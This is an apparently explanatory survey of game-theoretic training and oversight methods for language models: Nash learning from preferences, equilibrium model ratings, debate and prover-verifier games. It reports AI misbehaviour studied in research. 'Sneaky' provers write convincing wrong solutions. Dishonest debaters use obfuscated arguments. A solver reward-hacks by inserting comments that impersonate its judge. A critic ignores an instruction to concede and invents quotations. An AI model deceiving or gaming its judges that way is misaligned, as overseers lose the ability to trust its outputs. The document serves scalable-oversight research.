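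A stronger case for safety is that the game may bring out knowledge that a model has but doesn't express in its ordinary answers, which would help a supervisor who can't check those answers independently. But this works only if at least one of the model's two roles, generator or discriminator, tends towards true answers. A model that had learned to deceive could give the same false answer in both roles, and equilibrium-ranking would then return it with near-certainty. Prover-verifier games, which train one model to convince another, are a more direct attempt to deal with a misleading generator.

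## Training and ranking models by equilibrium over preferences

Equilibrium-ranking uses a game to choose among a trained model's answers. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) use a game earlier, while the model is learning from people's preferences. Nearly all of them worked at Google DeepMind, and three, Rémi Munos, Mark Rowland and Bilal Piot, had also worked on DeepNash. Other game theorists at the company applied similar ideas to ranking models, which also requires turning many pairwise comparisons into one overall judgment.

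### One score per answer

Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that fits these choices. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that score highly, usually with a KL penalty for moving away from the original model.

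Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If two answers have scores r(y) and r(y′), the probability that a person prefers y is

1 / (1 + exp(r(y′) − r(y))).

Equal scores give a probability of 1/2, and a lead of 0.69 gives 2/3. Each answer has only one score, so the formula assumes that people's preferences rank all the answers in a single order.

### A cycle of three answers

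A group's preferences may not fit any single order, even if each member's do. In an example from Munos and colleagues, three people rank answers A, B and C as follows:

| | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | C | A | B |
| Person 2 | B | C | A |
| Person 3 | A | B | C |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each answer therefore beats the next with probability 2/3. A reward model that gives each answer a single score can't represent these preferences, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. The best it can do is give all three the same score and predict 1/2 for every comparison.

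Now suppose two players each choose an answer, and a randomly chosen person decides which is better. This is like rock-paper-scissors, except that the stronger choice wins only two thirds of the time. A player who always chooses A, for example, loses two thirds of the time to a player who chooses C. A player who chooses each answer with probability 1/3 wins half the time against any opponent. Against A, the three answers win with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 2/3, which average 1/2. The equilibrium is therefore to choose each answer with equal probability.

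A reward model can also turn a small difference between groups into an all-or-nothing choice. Suppose that 32% of people share the first person's ranking and 34% share each of the others. On average, B now wins 51% of its comparisons with the other two answers, A wins 50% and C wins 49%. B therefore gets the highest score, and a model trained only to maximise that score always answers B, although 66% of people prefer A to B. The equilibrium changes only slightly, to 36% A, 32% B and 32% C. Munos and colleagues argue from a similar example that the equilibrium better reflects the diversity of human preferences.

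In the original example, though, the equal mixture satisfies people no better on average than always answering A, which gives one person their first choice, one their second and one their third. The mixture only ensures that no other way of answering would win most comparisons against it. A model that knew who was asking could give all three their first choice.

### Nash learning from human feedback

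Munos and colleagues replace the reward model with a preference model, which takes a prompt and two answers and estimates the probability that a random person prefers the first answer. A preference model can represent cyclic preferences, where people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. It should also depend less on which answers appeared in the training data than a reward model, whose score for an answer depends on what people compared it with.

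Write P(π ≻ π′) for the probability that people prefer an answer from language model π to one from π′. The two models' probabilities add up to 1, so the game is equivalent to a zero-sum game, and an equilibrium strategy wins at least half its comparisons against any opponent. Munos and colleagues add KL regularisation, so that the first player's payoff becomes

P(π ≻ π′) − τ KL(π, μ) + τ KL(π′, μ).

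Here μ is the original model and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps both players near answers like those the preference model learned from, because the preference model may be unreliable on others. The penalty also gives the game exactly one equilibrium.

Their algorithm, Nash-MD, repeats two steps, with a learning rate η:

1. Mix the current model with the original: π̄(y) ∝ π(y)^(1−ητ) μ(y)^(ητ).
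2. Favour answers that do well against this mixture: π_new(y) ∝ π̄(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π̄)).

The second step has the same form as piKL, with the mixture as the reference. In the three-answer cycle, suppose the original model gives each answer equally often, while the current model answers A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. With η = 1 and τ = 0.1, the first step changes the current model's shares to 76%, 12% and 12%. Against this mixture, A wins 50% of comparisons, B wins 39% and C wins 61%. The second step therefore raises C to 13% and lowers B to 11%, while A stays at about 76%. Later rounds move the shares closer to equal.

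With suitable learning rates, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the equilibrium and the model after T rounds is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). The bound applies to the latest model, not to an average over training. A weaker penalty (smaller τ) brings the equilibrium closer to that of the original game but loosens the bound. The proof assumes that the probability of each possible answer can be adjusted separately and exactly, which isn't true of a neural network.

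The practical version therefore uses sampled answers. The current model generates one answer, and a mixture of the current and original models generates another. The mixture combines the two models' probabilities for each token (a word or part of a word). Training makes the first answer more likely if the preference model favours it over the second, and less likely if it doesn't.

### The summarisation experiment

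Munos and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a preference model and a reward model, each with about 3 billion parameters, on 92,820 human comparisons. The preference model matched about 78% of held-out human choices, compared with 76% for the reward model. They then used PaLM 2, a much larger language model, to judge the summaries in place of people.

The main variable was how much of the original model to mix into the opponent during training. These are the win rates against a model trained with ordinary human-feedback methods:

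| Weight of the original model in the opponent | Win rate |
|---|---|
| 0 (pure self-play) | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% |
| 1 (original model only) | 14.8% |

A small amount of mixing worked best. The model in the last row beat the original model, its only training opponent, 94.3% of the time but did badly against the other models. Munos and colleagues suspect "preference hacking", in which a model overfits to the preference model's comparisons with one opponent.

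The 59.8% is the best of several settings, so it probably overstates the benefit somewhat. Munos and colleagues also say they did not aim to show that their method was better, since the two approaches relied on different learned judges. They didn't measure whether preferences between these summaries formed cycles, so the gain may have come from a slightly more accurate judge or a better choice of opponent rather than from handling cycles.

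### Direct Nash Optimization

At Microsoft Research, Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, looked for a more efficient way to approach the same kind of equilibrium. In theory, each round gives every answer a reward equal to its probability of beating the current model's answers, then shifts the model towards answers with high rewards. The average of the models from all rounds converges to an equilibrium.

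In practice, they couldn't calculate those probabilities, so they used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo as a teacher and judge:

1. The model being trained writes five answers to each prompt, and GPT-4 Turbo writes a sixth.
2. GPT-4 Turbo grades all six on a six-point scale.
3. The researchers keep pairs in which one answer scores at least 5 and the other is clearly worse, usually by at least 2 points.
4. They train the model to make the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one, using direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that needs no separate reward model.

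Rosset and colleagues repeat this with new prompts and acknowledge that the result resembles DPO applied several times. Grades on a six-point scale also put the answers to a prompt in a single order, so the practical method can't learn from the cyclic preferences that motivated the theory.

The results were strong for 2024. The AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark uses GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's answers to 805 prompts with GPT-4 Turbo's own. Six rounds of training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate from 7.0% to 34.4%, or from 10.8% to 33.1% after correcting for length. Its average answer also grew from 1,174 to 2,683 characters. In a smaller run of three rounds, accuracy on the GSM8K maths problems fell from 63.5% to 54.2%, although the average over six knowledge and reasoning tests rose slightly.

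The method also worked for other researchers. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) rebuilt it from the published description and applied it to two open-weight models, with GPT-4o as the teacher and judge. In their 2024 experiments, the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.8% to 18.4% for Mistral 7B. When larger open-weight models did the grading, 62% and 82% of these gains remained.

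The win rate fell by 6 to 10 points when training left out the teacher's answers, left out the pairs carried over from earlier rounds, or used only pairs in which the teacher's answer won. Changing the minimum gap between the better and worse grades made a difference of at most 2.4 points, even though the large gap connects the practical method to the theory. This suggests that much of the gain came from good examples and repeated training, and little from game theory. Tsai and colleagues state that the theory's guarantees do not apply to the practical method.

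Scores on the benchmark are also easy to inflate. Tsai and colleagues cite research showing that a judge favours models trained on data from that judge, and their own models were trained this way. In another study they cite, a program that gave the same specially written response to every prompt achieved a length-corrected win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0.

Academic interest has continued. Tsai and colleagues list several later algorithms that seek a Nash equilibrium of preferences, including one that reached 42.6% on AlpacaEval 2.0 with an 8-billion-parameter model and no proprietary judge. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) builds on Nash learning to study players who care about risk as well as average results. None of these papers reports that a company trains a deployed model this way.

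### How copied tasks distort a rating

Ranking systems make much the same assumption as reward models. Elo gives each player one rating and predicts that player i beats player j with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((r_j − r_i)/400)).

Chatbot Arena, a website where people submitted prompts and chose between two models' answers, ranked the models using Elo ratings. The Elo formula is the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale.

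Suppose model X beats model Y on a maths prompt and a law prompt, while Y wins on a poetry prompt. X has won two of three comparisons, which corresponds to a lead of about 120 Elo points. If someone adds three near-copies of the poetry prompt, Y wins four of six and leads by about 120 points, even though neither model has changed.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi et al., 2018) proposed Nash averaging to prevent this. Three of the four researchers, Karl Tuyls, Julien Perolat and Thore Graepel, had also worked on PSRO. In Nash averaging, one player picks a model and the other picks a task on which it will do badly. Each model's rating is its average result across the tasks, weighted by how often the second player picks each one at equilibrium. In the example, the equilibrium puts half the weight on poetry, and any copies of the poetry prompt share that half, so X and Y tie with or without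 the copies.

But maths and law also share a half, because the two models' results on them are identical. X therefore gets no extra credit for winning in two different subjects.

### Tasks as voters

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) found that this was a serious problem on real benchmarks. Nash averaging based its ratings on only four of 54 Atari games. On AgentBench, which tests language models on eight kinds of task, it used only two and put 86.5% of the weight on web shopping, the one task on which GPT-4 didn't come first. GPT-4 tied with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo.

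Their alternative treats each task as a voter that ranks the models. A voting rule then combines the rankings, so scores from different games don't have to be compared. They favour maximal lotteries, a rule that counts, for each pair of models, how many more tasks rank one above the other than the reverse. These margins become the payoffs of a zero-sum game, and the equilibrium gives each model a probability. This is the same calculation as in Nash learning from human feedback without the KL penalty, with tasks in place of people. Maximal lotteries put GPT-4 first on AgentBench, as did every other voting rule they tried.

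Maximal lotteries also protect the ranking from copies of a model, which can badly distort Elo. Suppose model A beats model B 55% of the time, B beats C 52%, and A beats C 90%. With ten copies of B in the pool, Elo predicts that A will beat C only 63% of the time.

Lanctot and colleagues left out protection against copied tasks so that evaluators could give an important task more weight. The extra poetry prompts could therefore still put Y ahead under voting.

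### Equilibrium ratings for language models

That may be acceptable when a researcher chooses the tasks, but on an open website anyone can submit the same prompt many times. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) therefore returned to equilibrium, using a game with three players. The "king" and the "rebel" each choose a model, and the third player chooses a prompt. The king earns more when its model gives the better answer, and the rebel normally earns the opposite amount. The third player earns more when the prompt shows a clear difference between the two models, whichever model is better. A model's rating is how much the king would gain or lose by switching to it from the equilibrium.

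A game like this can have many equilibria. A common way to choose one is to start with every action equally likely and gradually make the players more responsive to their payoffs. Copies of an action distort that starting point. With one maths prompt and three identical poetry prompts, poetry starts with three quarters of the weight. Liu and colleagues instead measure how similar the actions' payoffs are and give each group of copies the share a single action would get, so maths and poetry start with half each.

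Liu and colleagues tested the ratings on 17 models and 500 prompts, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. Its Elo rank had fallen sharply after 250 additions, but it stayed first in the equilibrium ratings even after 500. The exact guarantee covers only perfect copies, though the rankings changed gradually when the copies were merely similar. Because Gemini was judging its own answers, they warn against treating its first place as an objective result. The robustness test is more convincing, because the same judge produced both sets of ratings.

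In a simulation, they also added new models designed to get the highest possible rating. Under Elo, these models specialised in whichever skill was most common among the prompts, while under the equilibrium ratings they improved across a wider range of skills. Developers who compete on a public ranking may respond to similar incentives, although the simulation represents a model only as a list of skill levels.

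DeepMind's researchers have not settled on one method. *Deviation Ratings* (2025) extends Nash averaging to games with more players and proves that its ratings are always unique and unaffected by copies. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (2024) continues the voting approach. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly different methods approach a correct ranking as results come in. Elo was consistently reliable despite its known flaws. Soft Condorcet Optimization did about as well on simulated data and significantly better on Atari results. Elo's weaknesses may therefore matter most when someone has a reason to manipulate the data.

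### Whether this is alignment research

Munos and colleagues present Nash learning as a way to align language models with human preferences. There is a reasonable case for this, because a single score hides disagreement between people, and a model trained to maximise it may ignore a large group or exploit errors in the reward model. If some preferences form cycles, an equilibrium also represents them more faithfully than a single score.

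But the equilibrium can be no better than the judgements that define it. If 60% of people prefer a flattering answer to an honest one, there is no cycle, so the equilibrium without a penalty is to flatter every time. Training with a reward model would lead to the same behaviour. The same applies to a confident false answer that most judges can't recognise as false. A mechanism that combined several reward models could represent more points of view, but it wouldn't correct an error they all shared.

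The growth in answer length during Direct Nash Optimization may be a mild example. Rosset and colleagues describe the sudden increase after the first round as wasted effort on "a spurious signal". In their experiments, GPT-4 Turbo supplied the preferences, so the model learned to produce answers preferred by another AI system, not directly by people.

The experiments also measured general quality, based on which summary or answer a judge preferred. They did not test whether the trained model was harder to misuse or less likely to deceive. So far, the evidence supports Nash learning as a general training method that could make a model more useful, and perhaps fairer to people who disagree, but there is little evidence on whether it makes a model safer.

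The ranking methods could help safety more directly, because developers also use test suites to look for dangerous behaviour. If a suite contains a hundred near-copies of an easy test, its average score can hide one serious failure. Nash averaging would give that failure more weight, because its second player chooses tasks on which a model does badly. But the researchers tested these methods on games and general benchmarks, and none of the papers reports using them to decide whether a model was safe to release.

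## Debate and prover-verifier games as methods of oversight

Learning from preferences works badly when the judge can't tell a confident false answer from a true one. Research on scalable oversight looks for ways for judges to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a game for this purpose, in which two models argue and a person decides which one wins. All three were at OpenAI, and their work was aimed at safety from the start, unlike the research on Stratego and Diplomacy.

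### The debate game

In debate, two models see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a judge picks the model that gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so a developer can train both models by self-play.

Irving and colleagues give the example of choosing a holiday. One model proposes Alaska and the other Bali. Bali sounds warmer, but the first model points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't see a full comparison, but if each model always makes its best reply, this one exchange is evidence about all the arguments they left out, much as a single game between two Go professionals is evidence about who is stronger.

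The debate proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, both models should tell the truth at equilibrium, because a lie gives the opponent an easy win. The zero-sum structure alone doesn't guarantee this, because the equilibrium still depends on the judge, as it does in Nash learning.

Irving and colleagues treat the claim as a hypothesis. In a first experiment, a classifier identified handwritten digits from only six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing programs chose which pixels to reveal.

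### What a limited judge could decide in theory

Complexity theory sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. Alone, this judge can solve problems in the class P. If a model supplies a solution to check, the judge can handle the class NP, which includes puzzles like sudoku that are easier to check than to solve. If two models debate over many rounds, it can handle PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the computation would take exponentially long.

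Counting prime numbers shows how a debate can save the judge so much work. There are six primes below 16 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Suppose one model claims there are seven. It must then give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to seven, so at least one is false. The other model points to a half with a false count, and the process repeats:

| Range in dispute | True number of primes | Claimed number |
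|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 6 | 7 |
| 8–15 | 2 | 3 |
| 12–15 | 1 | 2 |
| 14–15 | 0 | 1 |
| 15 | 0 | 1 |

The judge only has to check the additions and notice at the end that 15 is 3 × 5. It takes four halvings to get from sixteen numbers to one, and about 30 to get there from a billion.

However, the second model must know which half contains the false count. It can work this out for a billion numbers, but not for numbers hundreds of digits long. The 2018 theorem avoids this problem by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

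### Obfuscated arguments

Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano tried the game with human debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions. At first, dishonest debaters won by being evasive or ambiguous, but new rules dealt with much of this. One rule, cross-examination, let a debater question a saved copy of the opponent that didn't know how the debate continued. But *Debate update* describes a problem they could not fix, which they call obfuscated arguments.

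Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test proves that it has prime factors without finding them. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits this into two claims, that there are no factors below some number X and that there are none above it. Both debaters know that one of these claims is false, but neither knows which. The honest debater can't point to the mistake, and dividing the range again doesn't help.

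In the physics debates, the dishonest arguments looked much like honest ones, so a judge may have trouble learning to distrust this trick. The dishonest debater repeatedly chose a subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and had about an even chance of being true otherwise. This produced a long argument with several mistakes, and nobody, including the debater, knew where they were. An honest expert may also need a long argument to explain something to a layperson, so the judge can't just reject long arguments.

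Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can support an argument only if the argument is short enough to search for mistakes or robust enough to survive a few. They thought no such argument existed for many important decisions.

### Doubly-efficient debate

The theoretical replies came largely from Google DeepMind, which Irving had joined. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid the problem by giving up the repeated division. (Georgios Piliouras is a game theorist at the company and a co-author of both of the protocols described here.) Their protocol has three steps:

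1. The first debater writes out its whole argument.
2. The second debater either accepts it or names one step as wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step.

When people may disagree about a step, the first debater also estimates how many would accept it. Suppose the first debater is reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out one study as badly flawed and estimates that 75% of people would agree with that decision. If the second debater objects, human raters consider only that decision. The first debater wins if close to 75% of them agree with it, and loses otherwise.

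"Doubly efficient" refers to the work of both the debaters and the judge. An honest debater needs little more computation than solving the problem alone would take, and has the advantage even over an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is.

The number of human judgements needed can still be enormous, depending on K, which measures how much small changes in people's judgements can change the final answer. Even if K is 1, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million samples of human opinion for one disputed step. The theorem shows that this number doesn't grow as the argument gets longer, and a practical version would presumably use far fewer samples.

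Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume that the models can predict human judgements accurately and that those judgements aren't systematically wrong. The hardest condition to meet may be that a debater can write out the whole argument in a form people could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a model's reasoning can be short even when a version of it that a person could follow is far too long to produce. For a large computer program, the debater would have to document why every line works.

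### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to dividing the argument but no longer require the critic to find the mistake. The critic becomes an "estimator":

1. The prover gives an answer, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim is true.
2. The prover divides the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how likely they are to be true together.
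4. The prover picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
5. The players repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

The prover gains by the size of the estimator's error if it names the right direction, and loses if it names the wrong one.

Suppose an answer depends on four subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither player can tell which. Under the original rules, a critic who guessed would pick a true subclaim three times out of four and lose. The estimator can instead say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be it. Each subclaim then has a 75% probability of being true, but the answer as a whole has a probability of zero.

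If the prover says 75% is too low for one of the claims, a person checks that claim. The prover gains 0.25 if the claim is true, which happens three times out of four, and loses 0.75 if it is false. The average gain is 0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0, so the prover gains nothing on average by hiding the mistake.

An honest prover is guaranteed a positive average payoff against any estimator, provided that it can answer its own subclaims and its argument is stable. For every dishonest prover, some estimator can keep the prover's average payoff low without using vastly more computation than the prover. The proof constructs this estimator with online gradient descent, a regret-minimising method that adjusts the estimator's probabilities until the prover can no longer find errors in them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also show that if the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator responds,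 the prover gives correct answers to nearly all questions at equilibrium.

Stability means that small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of being wrong. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, overturning the majority would mean discrediting a quarter of those favourable studies, so ρ = 4. An argument that needs all of its 100 subclaims to be true has ρ = 100.

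The protocol rejects a true claim if no stable argument supports it. This is safer than accepting a false claim, but it excludes some correct, delicate reasoning, which may include much of what people would want from a very capable system.

The estimator's computation could also be a problem in practice, because the bound on it includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is 4,096 for four subclaims and about a billion for ten. The guaranteed payoff for honesty is only 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the players divide the claim. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, that is 1/4,096, while a single human judgement at the end can change the payoff by as much as 1. Such a small advantage might be hard to detect in training.

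The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong. Three university researchers found and fixed the error and became co-authors of the corrected version, which appeared in July 2026. Other theorists are trying to do without the second debater. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies efficient single-prover protocols for the same kind of problem.

### Weak models and people as judges

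These theorems describe models that have already learned to play well. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) asked in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* whether debate helps a judge even without such training. The team was at Google DeepMind and included János Kramár, first author on the study of contracts in Diplomacy. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued for one of two answers, and the judges were mostly weaker models. The researchers compared debate with direct answering and with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single model that argues for the wrong answer half the time.

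Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. Its advantage over direct answering was much less consistent:

| Kind of task | Debate compared with the judge answering alone |
|---|---|
| Reading questions where only the debaters see the article | Better, but not better than giving the judge the article |
| Maths, logic, science and other questions where everyone has the same information | Small advantage or none |

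Consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant is so often wrong. The results are more useful when the model chooses its own answer. In consultancy, the judge was then just as convinced by wrong choices as by right ones, so training on those verdicts could reinforce the model's mistakes. In debate, the judge caught wrong choices much more often, although it also accepted slightly fewer right ones.

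People may benefit more from debate than models do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half the judges were deliberately given a false belief about the topic beforehand. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, while consultancy made no significant difference. Debate corrected some misconceptions but didn't make these judges reliable, since guessing between two answers would be right half the time. Weighted group voting did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

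Among the AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues cite *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) as a possible explanation for such mixed results. That paper found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

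### Helpful and sneaky provers

OpenAI took a different approach, using games in which the judge also learns. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to get a model to write solutions that people can check, a property they call legibility. A large model from the GPT-4 family, the prover, solved school maths problems, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scored how convincing each solution was.

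The same prover played two roles. In the "helpful" role, it was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role, for incorrect solutions that did. For example, a solution that scored 0.8 above the average for its problem received a reward of 0.8 in the helpful role if it was correct and −0.8 if it was incorrect. The sneaky role reversed these rewards. Any solution that scored below average received −1. In each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions from earlier rounds, then trained the prover against it in both roles.

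In an ideal version of the game, an equilibrium in which the verifier commits first gives overseers what they want. The helpful prover is always right, the verifier always believes it, and no sneaky prover can fool the verifier. In the experiment, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to deceive each new verifier, and its mistakes became subtler. The method worked when the verifier had roughly a thousandth of the prover's computing power. Training became unstable when the verifier was ten times smaller than that, and a verifier as large as the prover didn't become more robust.

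Kirchner and colleagues then gave human contractors 45 seconds to check each solution. When the researchers trained a prover only to be correct, it became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually unintelligible, and the contractors made more mistakes. After training, the helpful prover's solutions were as easy to check as before, and more of them were correct. But it solved fewer problems than the prover trained only for correctness, a loss of accuracy the researchers call a "legibility tax".

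Solutions written for a small verifier also suited people, which is encouraging. The finding that sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch comes from a pilot study with design flaws. Training also required the correct answers, which a supervisor of a more capable system often wouldn't have.

The method in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) might avoid the legibility tax. It leaves the model that solves the problem unchanged and trains another to rewrite the solution in a form that is easier to check. The rewritten solutions appeared clearer without any loss of accuracy, but the researchers have not yet measured their clarity with human readers.

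### Training a model by debate

Google DeepMind has since trained a model by debate without using the correct answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which the verdicts of another model, the judge, serve as the reward. The main weakness of RLAIF is reward hacking, where the model learns to exploit the judge's errors instead of doing the task better.

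Researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the debate version, the model solved a problem and then, in a second role, criticised the solution. The judge voted eight times on each answer. If it voted "correct" six times, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

Without a critic, the judge's scores kept rising while accuracy fell. The solver had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 60% of the way through training it did so in almost every answer. With a critic, this behaviour didn't appear, and accuracy stayed near its peak. These were the highest accuracies on new problems:

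| Training method | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| Reward based on the correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last methods, although that gap is less than five points. Debate's stability is more valuable, because a developer without the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

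The critic's behaviour was less reassuring. In one version, it was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but the reward for winning overrode this instruction, and late in training it rarely conceded. In early experiments without a word limit, it won nearly every debate by writing at length. Against a deliberately weakened judge, it invented quotations from the solution. Adding a round in which the solver could reply made up for much of the judge's weakness. Kenton and colleagues think critics will normally learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrain them. They report that Wells and colleagues, in concurrent work, saw this happen even as the solver's accuracy improved.

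A zero-sum reward gives the critic as much reason to invent mistakes as to find real ones. In another test, the researchers used the known answers to reward a critic for convincing the judge of the truth, but it learned only slowly. This result casts some doubt on the 2018 claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, at least with a judge this weak. Maths is also a favourable case because a judge can often check a disputed step. Claims about values or long-term consequences are harder to check.

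### Use in released models

None of these papers reports that a company has used debate or a prover-verifier game to train or check a released model. Kenton and colleagues describe a research experiment and say they plan to continue. Jan Leike and two others who worked on OpenAI's prover-verifier paper had left the company by the time it appeared. Harri Edwards, another contributor, later worked on the debate experiment at Google DeepMind. There has also been interest at Anthropic. In a talk titled *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman presented debates between AI systems with a human moderator as the main line of a research agenda, and credited a collaborator at Anthropic with helping to write it up.

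In purpose, this is still the work most closely connected to safety so far, because the researchers judged the game by whether it helped a supervisor. But people who use a released model rarely see a debate. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, they usually have to decide whether to accept one model's answer, perhaps after asking it some questions. This method is called consultancy, and DeepMind's AI judges were equally convinced by right and wrong answers when they used it.

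## Google Research's work on auctions and language models

Paul Dütting, Vahab Mirrokni, Renato Paes Leme and Song Zuo of Google Research, with Haifeng Xu of the University of Chicago, designed a game in which several language models compete to influence a single text. Each model represents an advertiser, and the advertisers' bids determine how much influence each one gets.

The four Google researchers work on market algorithms, and advertising pays for that work. Google's advertising revenue exceeded $260 billion in 2024, according to *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026). Google Research lists ad exchanges, budgets and bidding tools for advertisers among the group's subjects. This work overlaps somewhat with research on AI itself. Georgios Piliouras, who worked on the debate protocols, also wrote Google's survey of automated bidding with 25 others. Mirrokni now co-leads work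 on data for Gemini, Google's main family of models, and on agents and "RSI", presumably recursive self-improvement, according to his Google Research profile, *Vahab S. Mirrokni*.

### Why honest bids win in a second-price auction

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose a click is worth $4 to a shoe shop. Its gain depends on its own bid and the highest rival bid:

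| Highest rival bid | Shop bids $2 | Shop bids $4 | Shop bids $6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $3 | $3 | $3 |
| $3 | 0 | $1 | $1 |
| $5 | 0 | 0 | −$1 |

The honest bid of $4 is never worse than the others. The rival's bid sets the price and the shop's bid decides only whether it wins, so by bidding $4 the shop wins exactly when the price is below $4. In a first-price auction, where winners pay their own bids, an honest bidder gains nothing, so the shop would have to guess how far below $4 to bid.

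A page with several ads complicates this. Varian and Harris describe how Google and Microsoft sold search ads in 2014 through a generalised second-price auction, in which each advertiser pays the next-highest bid. Suppose the top place gets 100 clicks and the second gets 80, and three advertisers value a click at $10, $8 and $2. If all three bid their true values, the first advertiser pays $8 a click and gains $200. If it bid $7 instead, it would drop to second place, pay $2 a click and gain $640.

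Facebook used the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, which charges each advertiser what its presence costs the others. Without the first advertiser, the second would get 20 more clicks, worth $160, and the third would get 80 more, also worth $160. The first therefore pays $320 and gains $680. It would gain only $640 in second place, so it again does best by bidding honestly.

### Automated bidding

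Many advertisers now set a goal, such as getting as many sales as possible at an average cost of no more than $20 each, and let a program choose their individual bids. *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising* (Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues, 2024) explains how this changes the auction.

Suppose two ad slots are each worth $10 to an advertiser, and the highest rival bids are $6 and $13. An ordinary bidder would buy only the first slot and gain $4. A program that maximises sales value, as long as total value covers total spending, buys both, because $20 of value covers the $19 price. It bids more than 1.3 times each slot's value and uses the saving on the first to overpay for the second. If the rival bid what the second slot was worth to it, that slot has gone to an advertiser who values it less.

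When every advertiser uses such a program in second-price auctions, their total value at equilibrium can be as low as about half that of the best allocation. Finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard, and the programs may not reach one on their own. Aggarwal and colleagues cite work by Paes Leme and others in which two bidders can settle into different equilibria depending on where they start, and three can cycle forever, much like self-play in rock-paper-scissors.

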